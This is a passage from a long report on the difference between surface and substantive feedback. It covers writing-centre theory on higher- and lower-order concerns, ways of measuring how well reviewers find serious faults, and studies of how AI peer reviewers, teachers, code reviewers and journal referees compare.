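# Surface Polish and Substantive Critique in AI Feedback on Human Work

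## What separates a surface comment from a substantive one?

Feedback can address a work's surface (wording, grammar, formatting) or its substance, meaning whether the work does what it sets out to do. Writing teachers have warned for decades that a reviewer can spend a whole session on commas and never reach the argument. People now have the same concern about AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which they ask to comment on essays, code, research papers, proofs and plans. Checking whether the concern is justified requires distinguishing the two kinds of comment, which is harder than it looks.

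Here is an invented paragraph from a student essay in favour of banning phones in schools:

> Banning phones raises exam results. Hill Road School banned them in 2023, nine out of ten teachers there now say the corridors are quieter.

One reviewer writes, "Comma splice. Put a full stop after 2023." Another writes, "Quiet corridors aren't exam results. Did the results go up?" Both are right, but if the student fixes only the comma splice, the paragraph still gives no reason to believe its opening sentence. To address the second comment, the student has to find the exam figures, settle for the weaker claim that bans make schools calmer, or cut the paragraph.

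The remark about the comma is a *surface comment*, which addresses wording, grammar, formatting, naming or style without changing the claim, design or argument. The remark about the corridors is a *substantive comment*, which addresses whether the work's claim, reasoning, evidence, design or purpose holds up. Either kind can have any length or tone, so a page of thoughtful advice on sentence rhythm can still be a surface comment.

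### Higher-order and lower-order concerns

The best-known version of the distinction comes from university writing centres, where students bring drafts to a tutor. Mackiewicz and Thompson, in *The Global-Local Dualism in Writing Center Studies*, trace it to the marking of test essays. In the early 1960s Richard Braddock and colleagues favoured scoring compositions part by part, separating ideas, supporting material and organisation from diction, sentence style, grammar and mechanics. They also noticed that raters found this hard, because an impression of the grammar tended to affect the mark for everything else, which Braddock's team called a halo effect.

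Researchers who studied how students compose then found another problem with attending to the surface. Sondra Perl reported in 1980 that less expert writers corrected their sentences so early and so rigidly that they interrupted the flow of composing, and Nancy Sommers found that teachers told students to both polish and rethink the same passage. Kavadlo (2005), in a chapter of *Refiguring Prose Style*, recounts that the earliest writing centres were often remedial shops for fixing grammar, and that later centres wanted to shed that reputation and be something better.

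Thomas Reigstad and Donald McAndrew distinguished higher-order from lower-order concerns in their 1984 guide for tutors, *Training Tutors for Writing Conferences*. The four higher-order concerns are thesis or focus, appropriate voice or tone, organisation, and development (whether the draft has enough detail and support). They defined lower-order concerns as those "that deal with units of sentence length or smaller", such as sentence structure, punctuation, usage and spelling. They told tutors to put the higher-order concerns first. Tutors could leave lower-order concerns to the end of the session or address them along the way, as long as this did not draw attention away from the higher-order ones.

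Winona State University's *Self-Reflective Tutoring*, a tutor guide adapted from the 1984 book, illustrates this. The writer reads the draft aloud while the tutor follows on the page. The tutor asks what works best and which parts gave the writer trouble, then whether the information comes in a clear order, where the paper needs more detail, whether it answers the important questions and whether it has a focus. They turn to sentences only after that, and even then the tutor looks for the most common patterns of error and ignores the rest.

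Reigstad and McAndrew's reason for the order, which Kavadlo quotes, was triage. A session is short, so the tutor should spend it on the problems that do the most to make a piece bad. Other teachers give a reason that has nothing to do with importance. Bean, in *Save Time by Making One-on-One Conferences as Efficient as Possible*, says that lower-order concerns do matter, but that there is little point in correcting the comma splices in a paragraph the student needs to rethink from scratch. Saalmueller, writing for people who train new tutors, makes the same case, noting that a carefully corrected passage may not survive into the next draft. In the phone paragraph, if the student finds real exam figures, the sentence about corridors will probably disappear, along with its comma splice.

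These two reasons usually recommend the same session, which may be why people seldom separate them. They lead to different advice when a small fault matters a great deal. Bean's argument still allows the tutor to leave the fault until last, because the fix will take a minute whenever it happens, but on the triage argument it should come first. In 2000 Paula Gillespie and Neal Lerner effectively chose between the two when they renamed the lower-order concerns "later-order concerns". The new name keeps the sequence but no longer implies that these concerns matter less. Cross and Catchings (2018), in *Consultation Length and Higher Order Concerns*, read the change as an acknowledgement that sentence-level proofreading is necessary. University of Nevada, Reno's *HOC and LOC in revising* still uses the term "later order concerns".

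### What the critics object to

Mackiewicz and Thompson grant that the distinction is useful, but argue that it hides how closely wording and argument are connected. They support this with transcripts of real tutoring sessions. In one, a tutor they call Tony reads out a student's thesis, that imperialism and colonialism are "unhealthy ideologies", and suggests "unhealthy social structures" instead. The student likes it. This vocabulary suggestion also changes the paper's subject from a set of beliefs to a way of organising a society. Tony then asks what "unhealthy" means, for example whether it means bad for the people or bad for the country. Mackiewicz and Thompson point out that the student could organise the whole paper around the answer, covering the kinds of unhealthiness and how colonialism and imperialism produce them.

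In another session, a tutor changes "controller mother" to "controlling mother", which keeps the meaning the same. Both suggestions concern only a word or two, so sorting comments by the amount of text they affect would put them in the same category. In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed a better test, sorting revisions by whether they preserve or alter meaning. By that test, "controlling" is a surface change and "social structures" is a substantive one.

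People who use the two categories also disagree about what belongs in them. Reigstad and McAndrew counted voice and tone as higher-order concerns. Mackiewicz and Thompson found later studies that counted tone or style as lower-order, and others that returned style to the higher-order group. Reno's list places "transitions between ideas" under organisation, a higher-order concern, but "paragraph transitions" among the later-order ones. Barney, in *HOCs and LOCs and Even Some MOCs*, a textbook chapter for college students, adopts a third, "middle order" category and moves development and evidence into it. Under that scheme, the trouble with the quiet corridors is no longer a higher-order concern.

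Careful coding reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cross and Catchings sorted 657 comments that students wrote about their revision plans, and their three readers reached 91 per cent agreement on a trial sample. They still had to treat "word choice" as lower-order when a student had missed an obviously wrong word, and as higher-order when a second-language writer needed to discuss the connotations of several possible words. The share of comments counted as "higher-order" therefore depends partly on decisions like these, and two research teams could get different figures from the same reviews.

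Kavadlo goes further and disputes the ranking itself, arguing that higher- and lower-order concerns are "frequently correlations, not chains of being". Repetition often covers for a lack of specific support, and a comma splice can mark where a writer has not decided how two ideas relate. In Kavadlo's example, a student essay on forms of communication opens with a list of them (telephones, pagers, fax, postcards) and has no discernible point. Telling the student to work on the thesis might not have helped much, since the opening gave so little to build one from. The session focused instead on a run-on sentence about handwritten letters, in which the student was trying to say that letters take time, that they are more exciting to receive, and that people seldom use them. Working out how these ideas depended on one another produced at least the beginning of an argument, in a new sentence that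 used "although" and "because" to explain why the student likes letters but does not send them.

One essay, chosen because it illustrates the point, cannot show how often this happens, and Kavadlo accepts that a paper with no viable main point may gain nothing from a discussion of pronoun agreement. The idea works best for errors that occur where two thoughts meet, and the phone paragraph happens to contain one. If a tutor asked what word should replace the comma after "2023", the student might say "so", and the tutor would then ask what any of it has to do with exams. Discussing a misspelt "corridors" would not lead to a question about the argument.

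Second-language writers present the most practical difficulty. In *Guilt-Free Tutoring*, Blau, Hall and Sparks (2002) questioned the standard advice to tutor them in much the same way as native speakers. In guidelines reproduced in Sorenson's *Workshopping Our Non-Native-English-Speaking Sessions* (2017), they told tutors that they could mix global and local matters, and that dealing with local errors first can be productive when many of them obscure a paper's meaning. Carol Severino and Jane Cogie later wrote more bluntly that for many of these writers, language "IS a Higher Order Concern".

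Summers (2020), in *Developing Translingual Dispositions to Negotiate Gatekeeping in the Graduate Writing Center*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Summers studied a graduate writing centre at Liberty University in Virginia, where most of the returning clients were international students. She argues that grammar, style and word choice stop being lower-order concerns when a student's professional standing depends on them. A reader may understand such a student's paper and still hold the errors against its author. The study observed only four consultations, but its argument rests on the purpose of the writing rather than the number of cases.

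### Two scales in place of one

Most of these disputes arise because people use one pair of labels for both size and importance, which are different properties. Reigstad and McAndrew defined lower-order concerns as matters of a sentence or less, then described them as "less important kinds of problems". According to Sorenson, Blau and colleagues preferred "local" and "global", which classify problems by size without requiring the tutor to decide which are higher. Muriel Harris and Tony Silva had already classified errors by their consequences in 1993, using "global" for any error that interferes with the reader's understanding. By their definition, a student who writes "Those students are boring" but means "bored" has made a global error in one word.

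Keeping both, on separate scales, is simpler. The first scale is how far a fault extends. A *local* fault lies in one place, while a *structural* fault lies in how the parts fit together. The second is how much the fault matters. A *serious* fault defeats the purpose of the work if nobody corrects it, and a *minor* one does not. Combining the scales gives four categories, illustrated here with invented examples from four kinds of work.

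| | Local and minor | Local and serious | Structural and minor | Structural and serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Essay** | A comma splice | The only exam figure has the wrong sign: results fell after the phone ban | The history of phone bans comes after the argument and would read better before it | Every paragraph shows calmer schools, while the thesis is about exam results |
| **Code** | A variable has the name "tmp2" | A permission check has "or" where it needs "and", so any logged-in user can delete records | Two modules contain identical copies of a function that formats dates | Two services update the same account balance independently, so simultaneous payments can vanish |
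| **Proof** | A misprinted subscript that any reader would correct | One line divides by a quantity that can be zero, and the theorem is false in that case | A lemma appears after the theorem that uses it | The second lemma depends on the fifth, and the fifth depends on the second |
| **Plan** | The budget switches between "£5k" and "£5,000" | The permit application goes in the day after the deadline | Two teams write separate weekly reports on the same work | The launch needs trained staff, and the money for training comes from sales after the launch |

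The rest of this report uses both scales. The old and new labels agree in the outer columns. They differ in the two middle columns, where a reviewer can go wrong while appearing to follow good practice. A reviewer who has learned to put the big picture first may leave the permit date until the end, or never get to it, although the plan fails without it. A comment about moving the history section sounds important because organisation is considered a higher-order concern, but an author could ignore it with little harm to the work. The number of comments about structure is therefore a poor guide to whether a reviewer has found a serious fault, or has put it ahead of the minor ones.

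Software engineers already use a similar distinction. Google's *What to look for in a code review* lists the overall design of a change, which is a structural matter, as the first thing to check. Google also advises reviewers to write "Nit:" before minor comments, so that the author knows they are points of polish and can ignore them. The label concerns only importance, so a reviewer could attach it to a misnamed variable or a duplicated function.

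Neither scale is entirely clear-cut. Each wrong article in a second-language essay is a minor fault, but a few hundred together may leave the reader unable to find the argument. A fault's seriousness also depends on the rest of the essay. The paragraph about Hill Road School is a minor embarrassment if five other paragraphs contain sound exam figures, but a serious fault if the essay has nothing else. The purpose of the writing matters too. Barney notes that formatting counts as a higher-order concern in technical writing, where readers depend on it to take in a page at a glance.

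A reviewer who has only the text may therefore be unable to tell which faults are serious. Barney explains that tutors at Salt Lake Community College ask for the assignment as soon as a student sits down. Barney imagines a student who writes beautifully about a summer trip to the Chocolate Hills in the Philippines when the instructor had asked for a rhetorical analysis of an article. The paper may get no grade even though nothing is wrong with any of its sentences.

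## How can one tell whether a reviewer finds what matters?

If everyone agrees which faults in a draft are serious, one can count how many of them a reviewer reports, how many false alarms the review contains, and how far into the review the author must read to reach the serious faults. A reviewer who does better than another on one of these measures can do worse on a different one.

An invented draft has 5 serious faults and 15 minor ones. Reviewer A makes 4 comments, 3 on serious faults and the last on a minor one. Reviewer B makes 20 comments, 4 on serious faults, 12 on minor ones and 4 on faults that aren't there. Of B's first 5 comments, 1 is on a serious fault and the rest are on minor ones. Neither reviewer mentions the same fault twice.

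Studies that check reviewers against a list of known faults use one or more of these measures:

- **Detection rate** (or recall) = known faults that the reviewer reports ÷ all known faults
- **Precision** = comments that identify a real fault ÷ all comments
- **False-positive rate** = comments that report a fault that isn't there ÷ all comments
- **Detection within the first *k* comments** = known faults reported in comments 1 to *k* ÷ all known faults

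In medicine, a false-positive rate divides false alarms by the number of healthy patients. Nobody can count the places where an essay has no fault, so researchers divide by the number of comments instead. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, do this for papers to which they have added no errors. Unlike the rate in this report, theirs does not equal one minus precision, because they also allow a verdict of "ambiguous".

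| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, serious faults | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Detection rate, minor faults | 1/15 = 7% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Detection rate, all faults | 4/20 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Precision | 4/4 = 100% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0/4 = 0% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Emphasis: share of comments on serious faults | 3/4 = 75% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Serious faults detected within the first 5 comments | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |

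B is better at finding serious faults, with four to A's three. But an author who stops after five comments learns of three from A and only one from B. If B's other three come last, the author has to read all twenty of B's comments, including the false alarms, to learn of more serious faults than A reported.

The ranking of real systems can also depend on how many passages are counted. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave five AI models papers containing one planted error each and asked for up to ten suspect passages, the most significant first. Grok 4's top passage contained the error in 8.8 per cent of papers, compared with 5.9 per cent for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1. When up to ten passages were counted, DeepSeek found the error in 35.2 per cent of papers and Grok in 23.4 per cent, partly because DeepSeek usually listed about nine passages and Grok about five. Xi and colleagues treat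 the number of passages counted, *k*, as a stand-in for the reader's effort, and prefer Grok to DeepSeek when that effort is limited.

### Not noticed, not reported, or buried

An author may not learn of a serious fault because the reviewer didn't notice it, noticed it but left it out, or reported it somewhere the author never got to. The detection rate counts the first two failures but doesn't distinguish between them. B's report left out one serious fault, and we can't tell from the report whether B noticed it.

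Telling whether a reviewer missed a flaw or noticed it but didn't report it takes evidence beyond the report, such as the reviewer's notes or the response to a second, narrower request. According to Xi and colleagues, Liu and Shah (2023) found that models including GPT-4 were poor at finding flaws when asked to review a paper as a whole, and better when asked specifically to find errors. The narrower request may have made the models search more carefully, so this result doesn't show that they had already noticed the flaws and left them out of the general review.

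Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, a coding agent, on astrophysics papers with planted errors. It reported 28.8 per cent of the errors when given one sentence of instructions and 61.0 per cent when given long, detailed instructions, with the same model and tools. According to the logs, the agent wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts under the long instructions and none under the short ones. At least some of the errors it left out under the short instructions had probably gone unnoticed because it never did the calculations.

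A reviewer's notes would be more direct evidence. The reviewing system in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) takes notes on a paper's weaknesses, then selects points from them for the final review. If a serious fault is in the notes but not in the review, the system found it and left it out.

Detection within the first *k* comments is lower when a review buries critical flaws. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measure burial with a single score because they consider hiding critical flaws beneath formatting complaints a failure in its own right. Each valid fault in a review gets a weight of 2 if critical and 1 if minor, divided by log₂(*p* + 1), where *p* is its position. The score is the sum of these values divided by the sum the same faults would earn in the best possible order. Human reviewers and all five AI systems in the study scored about 0.97, which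 Phan and colleagues take as a sign that nearly everyone puts critical faults first.

The scale is more lenient than that reading suggests. If B put all twelve minor faults ahead of all four serious ones, the score (counting only valid comments) would still be 0.82, and a random order would average about 0.88. A reviewer who reported only one misprint would score a perfect 1, because the formula ignores whatever the review omits. The score measures only prioritisation, so it should be reported with a detection rate.

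### Where the list of faults comes from

The example included a list of faults, but nobody has a complete list for a real paper. Researchers have to obtain a list themselves, and every method of doing so leaves some faults out.

Researchers can plant errors in a paper, so that they know how many there are to find and can vary how much each one matters. Teo and colleagues mapped how the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers support one another, then had a model rewrite passages to contradict the rest of the paper. They treated an error as more severe the fewer steps it was from a main claim. Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark has three severity levels, "subtle", "clear" and "blatant", which partly reflect how conspicuous an error is. Percentages that add up to more than 100, for example, count as blatant. Blatant errors may be easy to find and still do little damage, so a detection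 rate that rises along this scale doesn't show that a reviewer is better at finding what matters.

Planted errors can also look out of place. Teo and colleagues had people check 50 of their planted errors, and the raters judged that 34 per cent did not flow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. The more basic limit is that a planted error usually has to be in a particular place. Zubeldia and colleagues exclude novelty, significance and missing controls, which have no agreed answer. The method therefore tests local faults, including serious ones, far better than it tests faults in a study's whole design.

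Tests that use errors authors really made avoid this artificiality. The errors usually come from papers that their authors withdrew with a note explaining why. A note can be as short as "Due to a flaw in Lemma 9, the paper has been withdrawn". The system built by Teo and colleagues complained that the correctness of Lemma 9 was "not convincingly established". It is debatable whether that counts as finding the flaw, and the choice of standard greatly affects the results. The system's detection rate was 16.11 per cent when the review had to match the note exactly and 26.07 per cent when a similar concern was enough. Withdrawn papers also provide only errors that somebody eventually caught, and they may contain others that the note doesn't mention.

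### Overlap with human comments

The remaining option is to use human reviews as the answer key. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a better AI review will overlap more with human ones. The best-known example is *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), which *NEJM AI* published in 2024.

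Liang and colleagues took 3,096 accepted papers from 15 journals in the *Nature* family and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, all with published human reviews. They had GPT-4 write a report on each paper in a single pass. It could take in only the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of text, a little over half the length of an average *Nature*-family paper, and no figures. GPT-4 then extracted the criticisms from every report, human and AI, and paired those that made the same point. The researchers checked a sample of the pairings by hand and found them reasonably accurate. Their main measure was the *hit rate*:

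Hit rate of reviewer X against reviewer Y = X's comments that match one of Y's ÷ all of X's comments

In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4's hit rate against an individual human reviewer was 30.85 per cent for the *Nature* journals, compared with 28.58 per cent for one human against another. For ICLR, the figures were 39.23 and 35.25 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the AI reports among *Nature*-family papers in the same journal and broad field, the hit rate fell to 0.43 per cent, so GPT-4 was not just giving advice that fits any paper.

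The hit rate measures agreement between reviewers and doesn't account for the faults in the draft. Suppose two people review the draft with 5 serious and 15 minor faults. Each makes seven comments, all on minor faults, and two of the comments coincide. Their hit rate is 2/7, or 28.6 per cent, the same as for Liang and colleagues' human reviewers, though neither has found a serious fault. A third reviewer who alone spots a fatal error would lower their own hit rate by mentioning it.

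Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeated 11.39 per cent of the points that only one *Nature*-family reviewer had raised, but 31.67 per cent of those that three or more had raised. It also matched comments that came early in a review more often than later ones. They inferred that GPT-4 tends to pick up major issues. That may be right, but several reviewers may also raise the same point because it is easy to see. A reviewer can ask for more datasets after a glance at the results, but has to work through a derivation to find a wrong step.

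Human reviews are also an incomplete standard for checking AI comments. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) sorted the reviewers' comments on 3,900 machine learning papers into 23 subcategories. On average, one reviewer covered 5.10 subcategories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.23. This doesn't prove that the reviewers missed anything, since a paper may not have a fault in every subcategory, but it does mean that an AI comment with no human match may still be correct.

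Length also distorts the measure. If three of A's four comments also appear among B's twenty, A's hit rate against B is 75 per cent and B's against A is 15 per cent. Liang and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the human list to the number of comments GPT-4 had made. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) instead averages over every possible selection of comments that is as long as a typical human contribution. This removes the advantage of a long review, but it also discards the order of the comments, so it can't show whether important ones are buried.

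A rerun of Liang and colleagues' pipeline provides the clearest evidence against relying on overlap. Teo and colleagues ran it with a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the withdrawn papers, and it found 2.37 per cent of the errors by the exact standard and 5.21 per cent by the looser one. Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, which the pipeline was not designed for, and it still cut off long texts. Even so, a method that had matched human reviewers on overlap missed nearly every error that led authors to withdraw their work.

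Overlap also does not measure progress very well. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. One AI reviewer recovered 27.1 per cent of a human reviewer's points, and a second human recovered 25.8 per cent. The GPT-4 study three years before used different papers and matched points differently, but it also found that the AI overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as another human did.

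### Judging the comments themselves

Other measures don't require a list of faults. The simplest is emphasis, or how a reviewer divides comments among categories. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 commented on the implications of research 7.27 times as often as humans did, and was 10.69 times less likely to comment on novelty. In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in eight later models, which rarely matched experts' attention to novelty but almost always matched their attention to validity.

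Such counts can show that a reviewer neglects a topic. They can't show that the comments on other topics are good, since a mistaken objection to a proof still counts as a comment on validity. In Teo and colleagues' tests, the rerun pipeline divided its criticisms among topics much as humans do, while the system that found the most errors in withdrawn papers was more than twice as far from the human pattern.

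Experts can rate the quality of criticisms directly. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether the correct ones were significant, and whether those of at least marginal significance had enough evidence. On a composite of the three judgements, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 per cent.

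However, Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. An average over comments favours whoever submits a short list of their best points, just as A scores higher than B on emphasis despite finding fewer serious faults. Ratings also leave out any fault that no reviewer raised, and they can depend on a comment's style or length as well as its content.

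Authors are less detached than outside experts when they rate feedback on their own work. In Liang and colleagues' survey of 308 researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers, 57.4 per cent found the comments helpful or very helpful. Teo and colleagues asked authors to mark individual comments from the team's system as right or wrong, and the authors accepted 92 per cent of the strengths and 68 per cent of the weaknesses. Some of the rejected criticisms were presumably wrong, but authors may have rejected others because they were unwelcome.

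Uptake, meaning whether the author changes the work in response, is harder to fake than a favourable rating. But it also depends on how quick the fixes are and how far the author reads. An author who reads only the first five comments from each reviewer and acts on them all will have taken up all of A's comments but only a quarter of B's twenty. B's lower figure would not be evidence about the quality of the fifteen comments the author never read.

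## How well do human reviewers find serious faults?

When researchers plant serious errors in medical papers and send the papers to journal referees, the average referee reports at most about a third of the errors. The best-known studies of teachers and programmers as reviewers record what they choose to comment on, so these studies provide little evidence of how many serious faults they miss.

### Teachers

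In *Responding to Student Writing*, Sommers (1982) examined the comments that 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma wrote on first and second drafts. All of the teachers also commented on the same three student essays. On a paragraph about the popularity of the Super Bowl, one teacher corrected the sentences between the lines and told the student in the margin to develop the paragraph and make it more interesting. The new material may replace the sentences the teacher corrected.

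Sommers also objected that the comments gave students "no scale of concerns". A remark about spelling looked as important as one about logic, and one teacher told a student, in a single sentence, to check the commas and to "think more about what you are thinking about". Because such comments aren't prioritised, the student hears about the serious problem but can't tell that it matters more than the others.

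Another essay had a serious structural fault. The student argued both that nuclear power is a bad option the country has to accept for lack of a better one, and that it is quite safe and ought to be the main source of energy. Sommers wanted the teacher to point out that each argument casts doubt on the other. The teacher instead told the student to open by announcing what the essay would say and to end the introduction with a thesis sentence, advice that would fit almost any essay. A thesis is a higher-order concern, so anyone tallying the comments by topic would conclude that this teacher had attended to what matters.

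For comparison, Sommers's team ran one essay through Writer's Workbench, a set of 23 programs from Bell Laboratories. Within minutes it listed spelling and punctuation errors, picked out wordy phrases, analysed sentence lengths and gave a readability score. These were all surface comments, but Sommers thought most of the teachers seemed arbitrary and bad-tempered next to the program.

The study does not count how often any of this happened. In *Recovering the Conversation*, Rutz reports that Sommers herself later said the essay reflected "the absence of any 'real' students". The essay examines only the written comments and leaves out what teacher and student had said to each other in class, which may have made a vague marginal note clear.

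Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford sampled 3,000 marked papers from more than 21,000 that 300 college teachers had sent them. Trained readers then counted the formal errors, such as missing commas and wrong verb endings. The teachers had marked 43 per cent of the errors that the readers found, according to *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* (Lunsford and Lunsford, 2008). In a new sample of 877 papers, collected about two decades later, teachers had marked 38 per cent, although the papers were two and a half times as long.

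Teachers leave most surface errors unmarked. Connors and Lunsford suspected that some of this is deliberate, with many teachers concentrating on a few errors at a time. But how often teachers mark an error doesn't closely match how much harm it does. In the 1980s sample, they marked 64 per cent of confusions between "its" and "it's", which rarely mislead anyone, and 32 per cent of vague pronoun references, which can leave a reader unsure who did what. They did mark half of all wrong words, which often obscure the meaning.

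In 1993 Connors and Lunsford returned to the 3,000 papers to study comments on rhetoric, meaning how well a paper works on its reader. More than half of the papers with general comments had one about supporting evidence or detail, and 28 per cent had one about organisation. Only 11 per cent had one about purpose and 6 per cent one about audience, according to a blog summary, *Teachers' Rhetorical Comments on Student Papers* (2014). Because the researchers told the study's readers to ignore remarks on grammar and punctuation, these figures can't show how teachers divided their effort between surface and substance.

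Haswell (2006), in *The Complexities of Responding to Student Writing*, reviews research in which teachers often believed they were stressing reasoning and awareness of the reader, while most of their comments dealt with surface mistakes and awkward phrasing. Teachers also differ widely in what they comment on. In one study Haswell cites, 32 per cent of a business law instructor's comments were about focus, compared with less than 10 per cent for each of the instructors in journalism, dental hygiene and psychology.

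Time is part of the explanation. Haswell calculates that marking 25 four-page essays at seven minutes a page takes between eleven and twelve hours. A reviewer can circle an apostrophe in a second, but has to keep the whole essay in mind to explain why two arguments conflict.

### Programmers

Many software teams require a second programmer to review each change before it goes into the product. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius (2009) classified 759 defects found in nine industrial reviews and 23 student ones. About 75 per cent had no visible effect on what the software did. They affected its "evolvability", or how easily other programmers can understand and change the code. The rest were functional faults, such as a missing check or a wrong calculation.

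The evolvability faults that make up three-quarters of the total range from misleading names and untidy layout to code whose organisation makes every later change risky, which could be a serious fault in a product that has to last twenty years. The figure also describes how reviewers' comments are divided between kinds of fault, not how well reviewers find each kind. Programmers usually run their code before review and fix the failures they see, so most of the faults left for the reviewer may concern maintainability. Reviewer B in the earlier example found serious and minor faults at the same rate, but still made three times as many comments on the minor ones.

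Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, asked whether reviews give programmers what they hope for. They interviewed and observed developers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44 per cent of the programmers ranked it first. The comments fell into nine categories:

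- **Code improvements:** better coding practice, removal of unneeded code, and readability, where the existing code is not wrong
- **Understanding:** questions and explanations about what a change does and why
- **Social communication:** thanks, encouragement and other remarks between colleagues
- **Defects:** places where the code is incorrect
- **External impact:** effects on code or systems outside the change
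- **Testing:** whether and how the author has tested the change
- **Review tool:** remarks about the reviewing software itself
- **Knowledge transfer:** teaching, such as a pointer to documentation
- **Miscellaneous**

Code improvements were the largest category, with 29 per cent of comments. Defects came fourth, with about 14 per cent, and most of those were small logical slips, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement. Such a slip can be serious, as the permission check with "or" in place of "and" showed, but very few of the defect comments concerned the high-level design.

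Bacchelli and Bird explain this by arguing that reviewing depends on understanding. A reviewer can judge the style of an unfamiliar function at a glance, but has to know what the surrounding system is meant to do before saying that the function does the wrong thing. Reviewers who knew the code well gave more useful comments. The many questions in the "understanding" category are therefore partly a way for reviewers to learn enough to make substantive comments, and counting them as neither surface nor substance would obscure that purpose.

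### Journal referees

Referees are the group whose detection rates have been measured, because medical editors have sent them papers with planted errors. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and 203 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* reviewed it. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a real paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed. They sent it to 420 referees, of whom 221 replied.

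The largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), also came from the *BMJ*. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They sent the three papers to the same referees several months apart, and trained some of the referees after the first paper. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports how many major errors the referees found in each paper.

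| Trial | Planted errors | Referees who replied | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | About 34% of major errors and 23% of minor ones |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 418 to 522 per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the 9 major errors (29%, 30% and 33%) |

Individual reviewers varied widely around the averages. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, describes the eight-error test in an imaginary conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. A few referees commented on four or five of the errors, more commented on one or two, and "quite a lot didn't detect any".

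Baxt's most worrying result was that 68 per cent of the referees did not realise that the results of the paper they reviewed did not support its conclusions. Still, the referees found a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones, so they were not distracted by small things as Sommers's teachers were. That comparison covers only planted errors, so a referee could have commented at length on punctuation without affecting the score.

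Referees probably noticed some of the errors they didn't report. One referee from the eight-error test later wrote to Times Higher Education about their review. They had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. That review would be scored as finding at most three of the eight errors. Schroter and colleagues also accept that some of their referees may have stopped once they had enough to reject a paper.

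Early stopping can't account for most of the failures, though, because referees who didn't recommend rejection found fewer of the errors. In Baxt's trial, those who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30 per cent, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17 per cent. Schroter and colleagues saw the same pattern with the error that referees caught most often, a biased method of allocating patients to treatments. For each paper, over 60 per cent of the referees who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. A referee who noticed this bias would have every reason to mention it before recommending publication.

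An incomplete list of flaws is a bigger problem for an author than for a journal. A journal needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, and most referees in both trials recommended rejecting at least one of the bad papers they saw. But if an author fixes the three flaws in a report and submits the paper elsewhere, the paper still has the others. The detection rate is therefore the more relevant figure for feedback meant to improve the work, which is what people usually want when they show someone a draft.

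Training helped a little. In the 2004 report, one group of referees attended a full-day workshop and another group worked through a package at home. On the next paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained referees. About six months later, the untrained referees had reached 2.71, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Even at their best, the trained groups missed about two-thirds of the major errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled this trial with three others and found that training had no effect on the quality of referees' reports, but the results varied widely and the trials were compared on overall quality ratings rather than the number of errors found.

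Credentials are also a poor guide to how well someone reviews. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews, which conflicts with earlier research that Schroter's team cites. A record of good reviews is a better guide. In an earlier study of a fictitious manuscript, Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

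### What more reviewers add

Journals usually ask more than one referee, so an editor usually learns of more errors than the average referee reports. How much a panel adds depends on whether its members find the same errors. Suppose an editor picks three referees at random from the *BMJ* group and they work separately. If a share *p* of all referees would report a given error, the chance that at least one of the three reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. Summing this chance over the nine major errors gives the average number the panel should find.

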